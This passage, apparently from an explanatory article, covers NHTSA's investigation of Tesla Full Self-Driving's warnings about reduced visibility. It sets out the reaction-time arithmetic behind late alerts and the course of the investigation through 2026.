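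Driver-assistance systems come under a separate rule, UN Regulation No. 171, which makes the driver responsible for the car at all times. An attentive driver can react much faster than one who has been reading. Vassilev and colleagues give a typical range of 0.5 to 2 seconds for human drivers. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 8 m/s², a driver at 100 km/h needs a warning at least 2.7 s before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. With two seconds' warning, the car still hits the obstacle at about 65 km/h, and with only one second the driver has no time to brake.

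### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Neither UN regulation applies in the United States, where the most relevant case is NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla introduced its visibility warnings when it began to stop using radar in mid-2021.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the software missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned of them only immediately before the crash. "Immediately before" doesn't specify a time, but by the calculation above, even a two-second warning would be too late at motorway speed.

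Tesla's records include other crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD missed the poor visibility or left the driver too little time to react. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same failure caused collisions in the two simulation studies. NHTSA believes it may not know of every such crash, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for part of the period.

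Tesla began work on a software update in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own estimate, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. Better detection of this kind would apparently not have helped in the other six, though it is unclear from the closing summary whether the software would still have missed the conditions or recognised them too late.

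Answers to the July letter should help separate these possibilities. Besides the four intervals, the letter requests the time between the last visibility alert and each crash, a list of conditions that the system cannot recognise at all, and the reason Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Drivers may take longer to notice a quieter alert, which can cancel out the benefit of a fast detector.

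In March 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of the investigation. The estimated number of vehicles rose from 2.41 million to 3.20 million (NHTSA, 2026, opening summary). The analysis could lead to a recall if NHTSA finds a safety defect, according to Business Day's *Tesla faces scrutiny over degradation detection failures* (2026). Tesla's answers to the letter were due on 12 August 2026, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the analysis as under way in October. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes this stage within 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.
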